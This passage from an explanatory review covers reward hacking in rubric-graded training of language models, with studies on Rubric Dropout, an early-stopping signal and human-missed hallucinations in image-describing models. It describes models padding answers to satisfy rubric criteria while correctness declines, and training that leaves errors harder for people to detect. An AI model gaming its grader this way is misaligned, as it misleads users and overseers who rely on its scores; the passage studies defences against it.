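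A stronger judge doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges that saw the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while strong judges that didn't see it preferred the starting model's. The trained model's responses improved mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. The rubrics in this experiment had no negative weights, which the method reserves for undesirable content. If a rubric gives credit only for including certain points, a longer response has more chances to include them, and false statements aren't penalized. Mahmoud and colleagues report a correlation and haven't shown that the rubrics' design caused the decline.

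#### Making the rubric harder to exploit

Many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model can satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick is always rewarded. All responses to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

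GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on other benchmarks. With the full rubric, the score Claude gave it on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. Over the last 200 steps, the score averaged 50.4% with the full rubric and 57.4% with half of the criteria missing. On difficult HealthBench questions, the corresponding averages were 28.2% and 30.1%.

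So dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Ending ordinary training at its peak would produce a better model than training to the end with dropout. But the peak is hard to identify, because the training judge's score keeps rising and Claude costs 20 times as much to run.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable the same responses are without it. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the expert panel's score peaked. Developers can use it to decide roughly when to stop training, but not to detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

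*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training begins. This could be combined with dropout, since repair changes the criteria themselves while dropout changes how often each criterion counts.

### Errors that people miss

Even when the best available judge is a person, training can favor errors that people overlook. Pang, Ye and colleagues studied this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (November 2026), using models that describe images. They built a set of 2,728 image-text cases and gave five volunteers per case 20 seconds each to decide whether the text matched the image. They classed 1,114 of the false statements as obvious, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, and 715 as elusive, such as calling a boat wooden when the picture barely shows its material. A false statement counted as elusive if at most two of the five volunteers judged it correctly, or if three did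 but slowly. The other 899 cases contained no hallucination.

Ordinary training with a reward for correct answers improved accuracy on both obvious and elusive cases, but not equally. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, it removed 58% of the errors on obvious cases and 36% of those on elusive ones. The remaining errors were harder to spot. Ten people looked at 100 false sentences from each version of the model and caught 70% of the errors made before training and 60% of those made afterwards.

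Removing a larger share of obvious errors than of subtle ones is enough to make the average remaining error harder to detect, so this result doesn't mean that the model learned to deceive. The total number of errors still fell, but readers who check the text catch a smaller share of them. The detection figures come from one model and ten readers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Pang and colleagues address this by penalizing a wrong answer more when fewer of the volunteers judged that case correctly. The penalty is four times as large when 20% judged it correctly as when 80% did. As with confidence targets, this works only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

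| Model | Elusive cases: before | Accuracy-only training | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9% | 44.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |

Compared with training on accuracy alone, the new penalty raised accuracy on the elusive cases by 5.78 to 9.72 points, and people caught 77.2% of the LLaVA model's remaining errors. But the method needs a reference answer for every question and human results for the difficult ones. A developer training a model to write biographies or give medical advice would first have to find the errors that readers miss.
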